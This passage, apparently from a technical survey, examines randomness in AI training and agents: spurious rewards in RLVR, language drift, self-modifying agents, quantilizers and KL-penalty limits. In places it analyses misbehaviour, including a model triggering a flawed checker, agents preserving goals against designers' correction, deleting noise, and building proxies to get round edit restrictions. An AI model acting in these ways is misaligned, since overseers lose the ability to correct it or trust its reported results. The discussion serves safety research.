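Qwen 2.5 sometimes writes Python code as part of its reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy rose as well. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one irrelevant prompt, without any training, improved the same model's score by 19.4%. If unrelated text can produce almost the same gain, the model probably had the skill already and was not using it consistently.

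Chen and colleagues dispute the role of the limit. They prove that without it, each answer's advantage under coin-flip rewards is symmetric around zero, and so averages zero. They also calculate how much the limit can change the updates, and conclude that its effect is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their account, the limit mainly lowers entropy, which doesn't reliably improve accuracy. They also find gains in Llama and QwQ models, which suggests that such gains are not limited to Qwen's mathematics models.

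A proposed alternative explanation is that random rewards do less damage to accurate models. If a model gets 14 out of 16 answers right, at most two wrong answers can be rewarded by chance. This helps explain why a strong model doesn't get worse, but not why it would improve.

Data contamination is another possible explanation, because a model whose original training data included the test questions may need only a little further training to reproduce the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which models were given the first part of each MATH-500 question. The Qwen model reproduced the rest of 54.6% of the questions, and a Llama model only 3.8%.

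Some of the gain may also come from how researchers measured the models' performance before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers' scores for untrained models differed from official or standardised results. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes made reasoning worse.

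### The same coin flips on different models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations with newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model could not have memorised. They used two saved versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more high-quality and task-focused text. The earlier version started at 2.5% accuracy and the later one at 13.5%.

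In 16 pairs of runs, both versions of the model trained on the same stored answers with the same coin-flip rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one 0.6. When they came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Both runs in each pair had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so the difference in their gains must depend on something about the model itself.

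In a second test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but still told the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a final line. After this training, the score of one version on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, every run stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training on meaningless questions can't teach arithmetic, so the instructions must have drawn out behaviour the model already had, such as reasoning in steps or using the right format.

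The most striking figures come from the best of many runs. The later version reached 80.0% in one run with the earlier version's answers, but its average gain there was 4.5 points. A designer should expect the average, since the best run depended on a lucky sequence of coin flips. The coin flips carry no information about which answers are right, but picking the best of 16 trained models by test score adds that information, because scoring the tests requires checking the answers.

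### Language drift

In most RLVR, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can write its reasoning in any way that leads there. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the odd vocabulary and grammar that can result. They measure language drift as the average KL divergence between human text and the model's text for the same prompts. They prove that this divergence can grow without limit during RLVR without the reward ever falling. When a model learns by imitating example texts, the divergence has a fixed upper limit, because moving too far from the examples would make the imitation worse.

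The proof shows that unlimited drift is possible, but not that it is likely. In experiments, Sullivan and Koller found more drift with RLVR than with imitation when the model had to learn something new rather than strengthen reasoning it could already produce. Separate runs from the same model and data developed different writing styles, as random wandering would produce if many styles earned the same reward.

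Some of the strange text in models' reasoning may be useful, though. Jose removed the illegible parts and found that performance fell considerably. If a style helps the model find answers, the reward reinforces it, even if it first appeared by accident.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that designers may have to choose between performance and readable reasoning. The theorem gives only weak support for this, because the measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that keeps perfectly readable reasoning but becomes more certain of correct answers also drifts from human text, since people are sometimes wrong. Sullivan and Koller reply that if the same reasoning now leads to different answers, its meaning has changed. That may be so on tasks people can't solve, but it doesn't show that readable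 reasoning must greatly reduce performance on ordinary ones.

Habits that don't affect the reward can also survive training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught models to reason in Greek by imitation, then trained one of them with RLVR, rewarding only accuracy. It still reasoned in the right language 98.2% of the time. The share of answers that did not follow the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards stayed flat. When a habit is this strong, training has few examples of the alternative to reinforce by accident, which fits the prediction that habits drift more slowly when one option is nearly certain.

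Random differences between runs can still be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated one of their imitation runs with three seeds, which changed only the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the data. Two runs scored 76.2% and 76.4% on the Greek test, and the third scored 68.7%. In one comparison, a model recognised 84.7% of true statements as true with one seed and 17.3% with another.

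### Values, habits and skills

Most of these changes are in habits and skills. The Qwen model that wrote more code after random rewards was using an ability it already had, and the later OLMo version seems to have done the same. A model that reasons in odd language may still be working towards the same answer.

The coding model trained with a negative J is harder to interpret. It may have learned to aim for wrong programs, or it may have lost the ability to write working ones. Its score of 0.16% is compatible with both. To distinguish them, researchers could ask it to pick the correct program from a pair, or retrain it with clean marks and see how quickly its accuracy returns. If it could still recognise correct programs but consistently avoided writing them, that would be evidence that its objective had changed.

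The model that used the word "python" comes closest to having a new objective, since it stopped solving problems and triggered the checker instead. A reliable flaw in the reward caused this, rather than noise, and a flaw that worked only half the time did not have the same effect.

Wandering could in principle change a model's values. A mathematics reward doesn't directly indicate how readily a model should refuse harmful requests, but the same parameters affect both mathematics and refusal. The probability of refusing might therefore shift by chance during training, in different directions in different runs. None of these experiments measured such shifts. Comparing models trained with and without noise, as proposed for the delivery robot, could measure them, but it would require many seeds. With only one run of each kind, an ordinary difference between seeds could look like a change in values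 caused by the noise.

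## Whether an agent that can rewrite itself keeps its noise and its goals

An agent that can edit its own program might choose to delete its source of noise or replace its objective, whereas training changes an agent's parameters without the agent choosing the change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes agents that combine a language model with fixed parameters and prompts, tools and code that the agent can rewrite. The agent generates these edits with some randomness, and each edit it adopts changes the agent that will generate the next one.

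### Why an agent would keep its goal

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave the best-known argument that an agent that can rewrite itself would protect its goal. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) describes several tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteract them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books and might acquire the goal of burning them, through a random mutation or a suggestion from an arsonist. The agent has to judge this change by its present goal, and it rejects the change because it predicts that its future self would burn books. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the argument with a machine that maximises paperclips and would expect fewer of them if it switched to minimising them.

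The same reasoning can lead an agent to remove noise. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to eliminate all their irrationalities if doing so doesn't use too many resources. By the averaging argument, choosing at random among options of known value is usually irrational. An agent that deletes its noise generator for this reason becomes less erratic and keeps its objective.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. A goal might refer to the agent's own stored goal, for example by rewarding the agent for having a different one. A complicated goal might take up so much memory that deleting its unused parts is worthwhile. An agent might also deter attackers by adopting a visible desire for retribution, even when retaliating would leave it worse off.

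*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a test for whether an agent's goal creates an incentive to tamper with that goal. Suppose an agent expects a score of 60 if it keeps its goal and 80 if it adopts the desire for retribution, both measured by its present goal. The test lowers the 80 to 60, so that changing the goal can't be worth more than keeping it. The two options now tie, whereas changing the goal was strictly better before. This difference in the set of best actions shows that the original goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper with it.

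In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may be right about rationality, but it doesn't change what an agent built to maximise its expected score will do. Such an agent calculates the effect of an edit before making it, while it still has its old goal.

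### Deleting a noise generator

Suppose an agent would score 100 points a day without noise but loses 2 of them to random actions. It has 1,000 days left, and it would lose 50 points once while rewriting and testing its program. If it has nothing to learn, it would lose 2,000 points by keeping its noise generator, so it should delete the generator. With only 20 days left, it would lose 40 points to noise, and deletion would not be worthwhile.

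The agent might also discover a better method through its random actions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such a method exists, that it is worth an extra 10 points a day, and that random actions would reveal it by day 100. The agent could then use it for 900 days, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 10 × 900 = 2,700 points.

| Plan | Loss from noise | Cost of deletion | Expected gain from discovery | Total |
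| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete at once | 0 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Keep for 1,000 days | 2,000 | 0 | 2,700 | +700 |
| Keep for 100 days, then delete | 200 | 50 | 2,700 | +2,450 |

The agent does best by keeping the noise until it has learned what it can. But if it could find the method through planned tests that lose it fewer than 200 points, it should delete the generator at once and run those tests.

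This calculation depends on the agent knowing that a better method might exist. If it wrongly puts the chance at zero, it deletes the generator and loses its best way of discovering the mistake. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues more generally that edits that raise an agent's expected performance can damage its ability to learn, so later feedback no longer corrects it.

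The agent would also keep the noise if unpredictability protected it from an opponent, or if its objective included a large enough entropy bonus, because removing the noise would then lower its score.

### Which utility function judges the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. At each step, the agent in the paper takes an ordinary action and can choose any policy or utility function to use at the next step. Ordinary learning methods such as Q-learning don't count as self-modification in this model, because their learning rule stays the same.

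The utility function gives each step a score from 0 to 1. The agent chooses the action with the highest

value = expected sum of γᵏ × (score of the step k steps ahead)

where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that calculate this value differently:

| Agent | Utility function used to score a future step | Policy assumed to choose future actions | Attitude to self-modification |
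| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one the agent will have then | Present or future | Seeks a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | Future | Avoids harmful edits |

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves, and a bug lets it type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. This edit is optimal for the hedonistic agent because it brings the maximum value of 100, which no way of playing chess can beat. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its moves, so the edit doesn't change its calculation. It may or may not make the edit, and could damage itself by accident in the same way. The realistic agent predicts that the edit would make it stop trying to win, and it rejects the edit because it scores that future by its present utility function.

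Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy also acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations the agent actually reaches. Hibbard had already proved, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent which edits itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues extended this to agents that may choose freely between equally good edits.

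They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is almost true by definition. The theorems are more useful for showing that Omohundro's argument requires the agent to predict the effects of its edits correctly and judge them by its present goal. A realistic agent could still alter the chess program so that it reports false wins, and it would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen goal.

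According to Everitt and colleagues, a realistic agent may also rewrite itself to stop exploring, because random exploration usually lowers expected utility. So an agent that keeps its goal because doing so maximises expected utility can remove its noise for the same reason. But the theorem assumes a perfect optimiser, so it doesn't cover an agent that loses 2% of its score to random actions.

### When the agent is imperfect

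Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied four imperfections an agent may have. It may choose actions whose value is up to ε below the best available. At any step, its utility function may be wrong by up to ε, or its predicted probabilities may be wrong by up to ε. Finally, it may discount the future too heavily, using a factor γ smaller than the correct factor γ*.

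They derived limits on how much value the agent can lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could still achieve. In the table, k is the number of steps it takes for the agent's own discounting to halve the weight of a reward.

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | Example with γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor choices | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 2: 2 out of 100 at first, 5.5 after 100 steps, 100 after about 390 |
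| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 2 out of 100 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: 99.5 out of 100 |
| Wrong discounting | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*) | γ* = 0.999: about 867 out of 1,000 |

Only the limit for poor choices grows with time. Suppose the agent works perfectly for 390 steps and then rewrites itself into a program that does nothing useful. Valued from the start, the entire later loss is only 100 × 0.99³⁹⁰, or about 2 points. An agent allowed to make errors worth 2 points could therefore accept this plan, even though someone who still depends on it at step 391 would get nothing useful from it. With heavier discounting (γ = 0.9) and the same 2% error, the collapse can come after 37 steps.

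Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way because the agent still chooses what is best according to its slightly wrong beliefs, and won't rewrite itself into something it considers worse. These errors can still be harmful. Suppose one action is safe and another has a 2% chance at each step of ending all future reward, but the agent believes that both carry a 1% risk. It then has no reason to prefer the safe action. If it always takes the risky one, it gets only about a third of the possible reward, even though its probabilities are never off by more than one percentage point.

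Random errors in the agent's knowledge also make it perform worse. In one of Tětek and colleagues' examples, the utility function is randomly too high or too low by 0.01, and the agent loses 0.5 out of 100 on average, a quarter of the worst-case loss. The errors don't cancel out because the agent compares the wrong scores when choosing between actions.

The growing limit doesn't predict how much damage injected noise will do. A fixed generator that lowers performance by 2 points still lowers it by 2 points at step 390. The damage grows only if errors affect the agent's edits, and the limit assumes they do so in the worst possible way. Tětek and colleagues note that an analysis of random errors could look very different, and they leave it for future work. They also compare the self-modifying agent with a fixed one whose error stays within ε in every situation. Without that restriction, a fixed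 program could be written to stop working after 390 steps, and it would fail just as badly without editing itself.

Designers can still reduce the risk by not using randomness to choose edits. If one edit in 1,000 is random and harmful, an agent that makes 500 edits has a 39% chance of making at least one such edit. If the edit damages only the policy, a later version with the original objective may notice and repair it, but if it changes the objective, later versions will judge repairs by the new objective and may reject them to preserve it.

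### Keeping noise that the agent would remove

A designer who relies on noise can't assume that a capable agent will leave the noise in place. Omohundro warned that an agent forbidden to edit itself might build a proxy to do what it cannot do itself. A language model agent may be unable to change its decoder, but it could write a program that makes no random choices and use it to carry out the task. Restricting access to the temperature setting would not prevent this.

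Designers could instead choose an objective that doesn't reward the agent for resisting changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* defines a goal as recursively corrigible if an agent with that goal accepts updates to it, and any agents it has an incentive to create also have recursively corrigible goals. The definition covers only goals, so an agent could accept every update to its goal and still delete a noise generator that lowers its score.

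*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes adding a goal that guides the system towards stable goals, using the contraction mapping theorem. A contraction brings any two points closer together at every step, so repeating it leads to a single end point. If each edit reduced the distance to that point by 10%, about 35% of the distance would remain after ten edits. The effect of small random disturbances would stay limited, as it did for the robot that corrected a tenth of its deviation at each step. But the end point is the same whatever goals the system starts with, so convergence alone doesn't ensure the agent keeps the goal its designers gave it.

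Noise can also make self-improvement fail without any attempt to remove it. In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025), an agent proposes changes to itself and checks them with an internal score. Let ρ measure how well that score agrees with real performance, with 1 for full agreement. The changes help on average only while ρ stays above roughly

(step size × curvature × total noise variance) ÷ (2 × squared size of the best improvement)

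where curvature measures how quickly the direction of improvement changes, and the total variance adds the noise in proposing changes to the noise in checking them. Doubling this variance doubles the agreement that the agent needs. The paper also assumes that ρ falls as the agent optimises its internal score. If ρ starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 per round, a threshold of 0.2 allows eight rounds and a threshold of 0.4 only six. Fresh human data or a better checker can raise ρ again. The formula is an approximation and the falling ρ is a heuristic, so these figures illustrate the relationship and don't predict when a real agent would fail.

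Even removing all the noise wouldn't make repeated edits safe. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every edit can raise a test score while real performance falls. For example, a program might answer ten questions correctly but too slowly for the test to count any of them. Each edit speeds up one answer and breaks another. After five edits, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of questions the program answers correctly has fallen from 10 to 5. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

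### Agents without an explicit utility function

These theorems all assume that the agent has a definite standard for comparing futures, and in most of them that standard is a utility function. *AI prediction case study 5* identifies the claim that AI systems will seek to re-express their goals as utility functions as a key assumption in Omohundro's argument. It also points out that many people don't want the kind of self-improvement he describes. A trained network may have no separate part that stores its goal, and its preferences may change with the context. It could then approve an edit to itself in one context and reject the same edit in another.

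Coding agents already show some of this inconsistency without rewriting themselves. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Haiku 4.5 followed its instructions strictly until the researchers pressured it by appealing to a safety-related value. GPT-5 mini drifted most towards such values, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. An agent that gives up an assigned constraint under pressure may not keep it when editing its own prompt.

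*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) tested agents that could edit written statements of their values. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, performance differences between agents with different values were about a third as large when the agents could edit those values at every iteration. Agents that started with "openness", one of the best-performing values, did worse when they could edit it, while those that started with "conservation", one of the worst, did better.

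This may mean that the agents didn't preserve their assigned values, but the scores don't prove it. When the researchers reworded the openness statement in three ways that kept its meaning, all three versions scored lower than the original, so some of the fall could come from the change of wording. Even if the values did change, the agents might have moved towards the model's usual preferences, or made random edits that weakened every statement. Comparing the rewritten statements across many runs could separate these explanations, since the statements would be more alike if the agents were moving towards the same preferences than if the edits were random.

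## Random choice as a limit on how hard a system optimises

An agent that maximises its score has a reason to delete any noise that lowers it. Instead of maximising, a quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary options, because the option with the very highest score may owe that score to a flaw in the objective. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this design in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system designed to cure cancer. If its objective measures only cancer rates, the system might lower them by spreading another fatal illness. Unlike the random errors behind the optimiser's curse, a flaw like this doesn't disappear when the agent scores the option again.

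*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a language model can write three responses to a prompt. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the reward model wrongly counts as quality.

| Response | Usual probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
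| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward correctly ranks A above B, and these two make up 98% of what the model normally writes, so the reward looks reliable in ordinary use. But a model that maximises it always writes C, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

### Taylor's algorithm

A quantilizer makes a decision in four steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives each option a probability according to how ordinary it is, for example how likely a person would be to choose it.
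2. It ranks the options by score.
3. It goes down the ranking from the top until the base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. If the last option would take the total over q, it counts only the part that fits.
4. It draws one of these options at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

With q at 10%, response C contributes its full 2% and response A fills the other 8%. The quantilizer therefore writes C 20% of the time and A 80%.

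| q | A | B | C | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 96% | 0 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 80% | 0 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

At q = 100%, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the options in that distribution. Quality is highest in between, where the quantilizer avoids B but rarely reaches C. Every row uses the same flawed objective, so the randomness doesn't correct the flaw, but it does limit how far the agent exploits it.

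### The bound on harm

Let D(a) be the base probability of option a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The last step divides by q, so no option can become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now suppose each option does some harm that the score leaves out, and that this harm is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all options gives

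expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

If an ordinary choice has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster and q is 1%, the quantilizer's choice has at most a one in 10,000 chance. Over 1,000 decisions, its total risk is at most 10%, provided the bound applies to each decision separately. Choosing directly from the base distribution 1,000 times would carry a risk of about 0.1%. The quantilizer's risk reaches the upper bound only if all the harmful options are among the top-scoring 1%.

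No similar bound exists for an agent that always takes the top option. If the base risk is one in a million, there could be a single option that people choose once in a million times and that always ends in disaster, and that option might have the highest score. The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* points out that giving the agent a bonus for ordinary options doesn't solve this, because the agent still settles on one option. The averaging argument against random choice remains valid, since at least one of the options in the top 1% does no more harm than their average, but the designers don't know which one.

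Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any method that never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Any other method within this limit gives some probability to lower-scoring options when it could still give more to a better one.

### Lost performance

A larger q is safer but lowers the expected score. Suppose the scores of ordinary options follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and these options do an average of 0.01 in hidden harm on the same scale.

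| q | Average score | Most hidden harm possible | Guaranteed result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The score rises slowly as q falls, while the possible harm grows tenfold each time q falls to a tenth. Here the best guarantee comes from a q of 2% to 3%. If the harm were 0.0001, a much smaller q would be best, but to choose it, designers would need a good estimate of a harm that their objective leaves out. A quantilizer also helps little with tasks that need very unusual solutions. If people find a working plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q at 1% finds one at most once in 10,000.

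### Choosing the base distribution

The bound is only relative to the base distribution, so it gives little protection if ordinary choices are already dangerous. If the base risk is 1% and q is 1%, the bound on the quantilizer's risk is 100%. *When to use quantilization* argues that designers can forget to include some harms in the objective, as long as the people whose behaviour they copy rarely cause those harms.

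Hidden benefits can break the guarantee as well. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended Taylor's proof to options that may be better than their score suggests, by at most c. If the base distribution has an average hidden loss of k, the quantilizer's hidden loss can be as large as

k/q + c × (1 − q)/q

Suppose 99% of ordinary options have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 99. These cancel out, so the base distribution looks harmless on average. But if the harmful options have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q at 1% always picks one of them. Carey proved that when hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only imitating the base distribution gives any guarantee. When only the harm is limited, either imitation or plain maximisation gives the best guarantee.

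These conditions are hard to check for an AI system that acts in the wider world, where an ordinary action can have very large effects, good or bad. They are more plausible for narrow tasks that people already do safely.

The base distribution also affects whether an agent might build or call on a maximiser to do the work, as Omohundro feared an agent forbidden to edit itself would. An agent that only has to reach a minimum score might do this, because handing the task to a maximiser is a good way to reach it. According to MIRI, a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. But if people routinely delegate tasks to powerful optimisers, the base distribution will include that too.

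### Repeated decisions and harm in several steps

The figure of 10% over 1,000 decisions assumes that ordinary choices stay equally safe throughout. If earlier choices lead the agent into an unfamiliar situation, an action that is normally harmless may become dangerous, and the limit for each later decision rises.

Some harms also need several steps, none of which is harmful alone. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions, each with an independent probability of one in 1,000 under the base distribution. The combined probability is one in a billion. A quantilizer that draws each action separately with q at 1% could take each one 10% of the time. This would raise the combined probability to one in 1,000, an increase by a factor of a million instead of the maximum of 100 for a single draw.

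Designers can avoid this by having the agent rank whole plans and draw once from the top 1% of them, which limits the probability of the disaster to at most one in 10 million. However, the agent loses most of the benefit of choosing. With 1,000 independent steps scored on the bell curve above, drawing from the top 1% at each step gains about 2,670 in total, while drawing one plan from the top 1% of plans gains about 84.

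*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to agents that act repeatedly in the Markov decision processes described earlier. It proves that an agent can calculate the right policy in a reasonable time, and that the policy needs to depend only on the agent's present state. But it assumes that the hidden costs are independent, and a harm that builds up over several coordinated steps violates that assumption.

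### Three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks, each with a deliberately flawed reward. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. In another, a car had to reach a finish line quickly but was rewarded for being far to the right. In the third, a pinball player was rewarded for its game score, but the true measure also penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely.

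People supplied 3,835 attempts at hopping, 901 drives and 380 pinball games as examples of ordinary behaviour. Carey ranked these by the flawed reward and trained networks to imitate the highest-ranked fraction. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the examples and with an agent that maximised the flawed reward.

The maximiser exploited the flaw in every task. For example, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the car stayed on the right-hand hill. Measured by what the designer intended, quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q at 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of Taylor's guarantee.

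The small number of examples may explain part of this, since the best 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games. A trained network also only approximates the behaviour it imitates, so the 1/q limit doesn't strictly apply to it. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence for imitating people over maximising a flawed reward than for quantilizing over imitating people.

### The penalty used for language models

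Companies commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores the responses. To stop the language model exploiting the reward model's errors, training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this training. The language model then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

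where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability in the reference model) × exp(reward/β)

This is the softmax rule with temperature β, weighted by each response's initial probability. For the three responses above, a β of 0.05 gives A a probability of 89% and an average quality of 0.86. At a β of 0.001, the model nearly always writes C, and average quality falls to 0.40. In this example, lowering β has much the same effect as lowering q.

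The difference appears when a rare response has an extremely high score. Making the model always write a response that had probability p incurs a penalty of β × ln(1/p). This penalty is 13.8β for a one-in-a-million response and only 27.6β for a one-in-a-trillion response, so a high enough score outweighs it. A quantilizer with q at 1% picks a one-in-a-million response with probability at most 1 in 10,000, however high its score is.

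### When the penalty fails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that under some conditions even a very strict penalty is not enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the reward is true quality plus an error, and the result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

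For example, suppose the reference model has probability 1/t³ of writing a response with an error above t, and a new model has probability 10/t of doing so but is otherwise unchanged.

| Error above | Probability in the reference model | Probability in the new model | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

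The average reward rises by more than 10 in every row, even as the new model gets closer to the reference model. In the last row, the new model writes ordinary responses 99.9% of the time, so their quality has hardly changed and the entire gain comes from errors. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. By "catastrophic" they mean that optimising achieves no more than leaving the model alone, not that the model does great harm. They proved that such models exist, but not that training would find them. They think training would more likely let the divergence grow as well.

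Their paper also covers an agent that chooses at random among all responses scoring above a threshold, which is effectively a quantilizer. If the errors in the score are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to the reference model's level. The 1/q bound on harm still holds, but making q very small brings no benefit.

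With light-tailed errors that are independent of quality, both methods work much better, and quality can keep rising as the optimisation gets stronger. This can fail if the errors depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, responses within one standard deviation of the average have errors that average zero with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. A reward of 6 requires either a response of quality 6, about one in a billion, or something like an average response with an error of 6, about one in 740. Selecting for very high rewards therefore selects average responses, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

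To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured two reward models on up to 30,000 random token sequences and one of them on 16,000 responses from a Llama model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A model that wrote the best one 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search therefore found no way to gain much reward while keeping the KL penalty small, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

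But Gao and colleagues had earlier found that training too hard against a reward model lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors and quality are probably not independent, and they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far. Designers can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but this can introduce a new flaw. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

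### Limits on sampling, and better rewards

Best-of-N sampling limits optimisation without further training. The model samples N responses, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The system can return a harmful response only if at least one of the N is harmful, so the risk is at most N times the risk from a single sampled response. When N is 100, this bound is the same as for a quantilizer with q at 1%.

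As N grows, the returned response becomes less typical of the model's output, and its true quality can fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Huang and colleagues to keep the distribution of returned responses close to the model's own, but instead makes the reward estimates more cautious. It trains this adjustment only on the GSM8K problems, then applies it to harder mathematics and to BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. This tests whether the adjustment works on unfamiliar questions, where reward models are most likely to be wrong.

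Designers can also try to find the errors before optimising. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers an automatic judge whose scores agree with the true reward on typical responses but are too high for a few rare ones. A language model trained with the usual penalty can then score well with the judge but badly on the true reward. Adjusting the judge to fit correct marks for a sample of the model's responses may not help, because the sample can miss the rare cases. If one response in 10,000 is overrated, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including an overrated one.

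The paper proposes envelope sampling, which chooses the responses to mark so that they cover the range of models that training might produce. It proves that the remaining loss depends on how accurate the adjusted judge is on the marked responses and how well those responses cover that range. In a simplified setting, no other way of choosing responses needs fewer marks. This random sampling helps correct the reward, whereas a quantilizer leaves the reward unchanged and limits how much the agent can gain from errors in it.

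### Random numbers in "guiding code"

A LessWrong post proposes, more loosely, putting a random number generator into the "guiding code" of a very capable AI system, on the theory that the system could not predict true randomness and so could not get around the safeguard. The post does not explain how the numbers would keep the system aligned. A random number contains no information about which actions are good, and an agent with a harmful objective that acts at random 10% of the time still pursues that objective the other 90%. A quantilizer's bound comes from the base distribution and the limit on each option's probability, not from the agent's inability to predict the draw.

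In the discussion of his post *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked whether a system can be predictable and still be impossible for an adversary to exploit. Yudkowsky, the critic of noise in algorithms, replied that security rests on behaviour people understand. He allowed a few exceptions where designers randomise within a narrow, well-understood range, as they do with private keys and memory locations, without randomising the code itself. A quantilizer could be one of these exceptions, but only if its designers understand the base distribution well enough to know how dangerous ordinary choices are.

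## How designers keep exploration from doing harm

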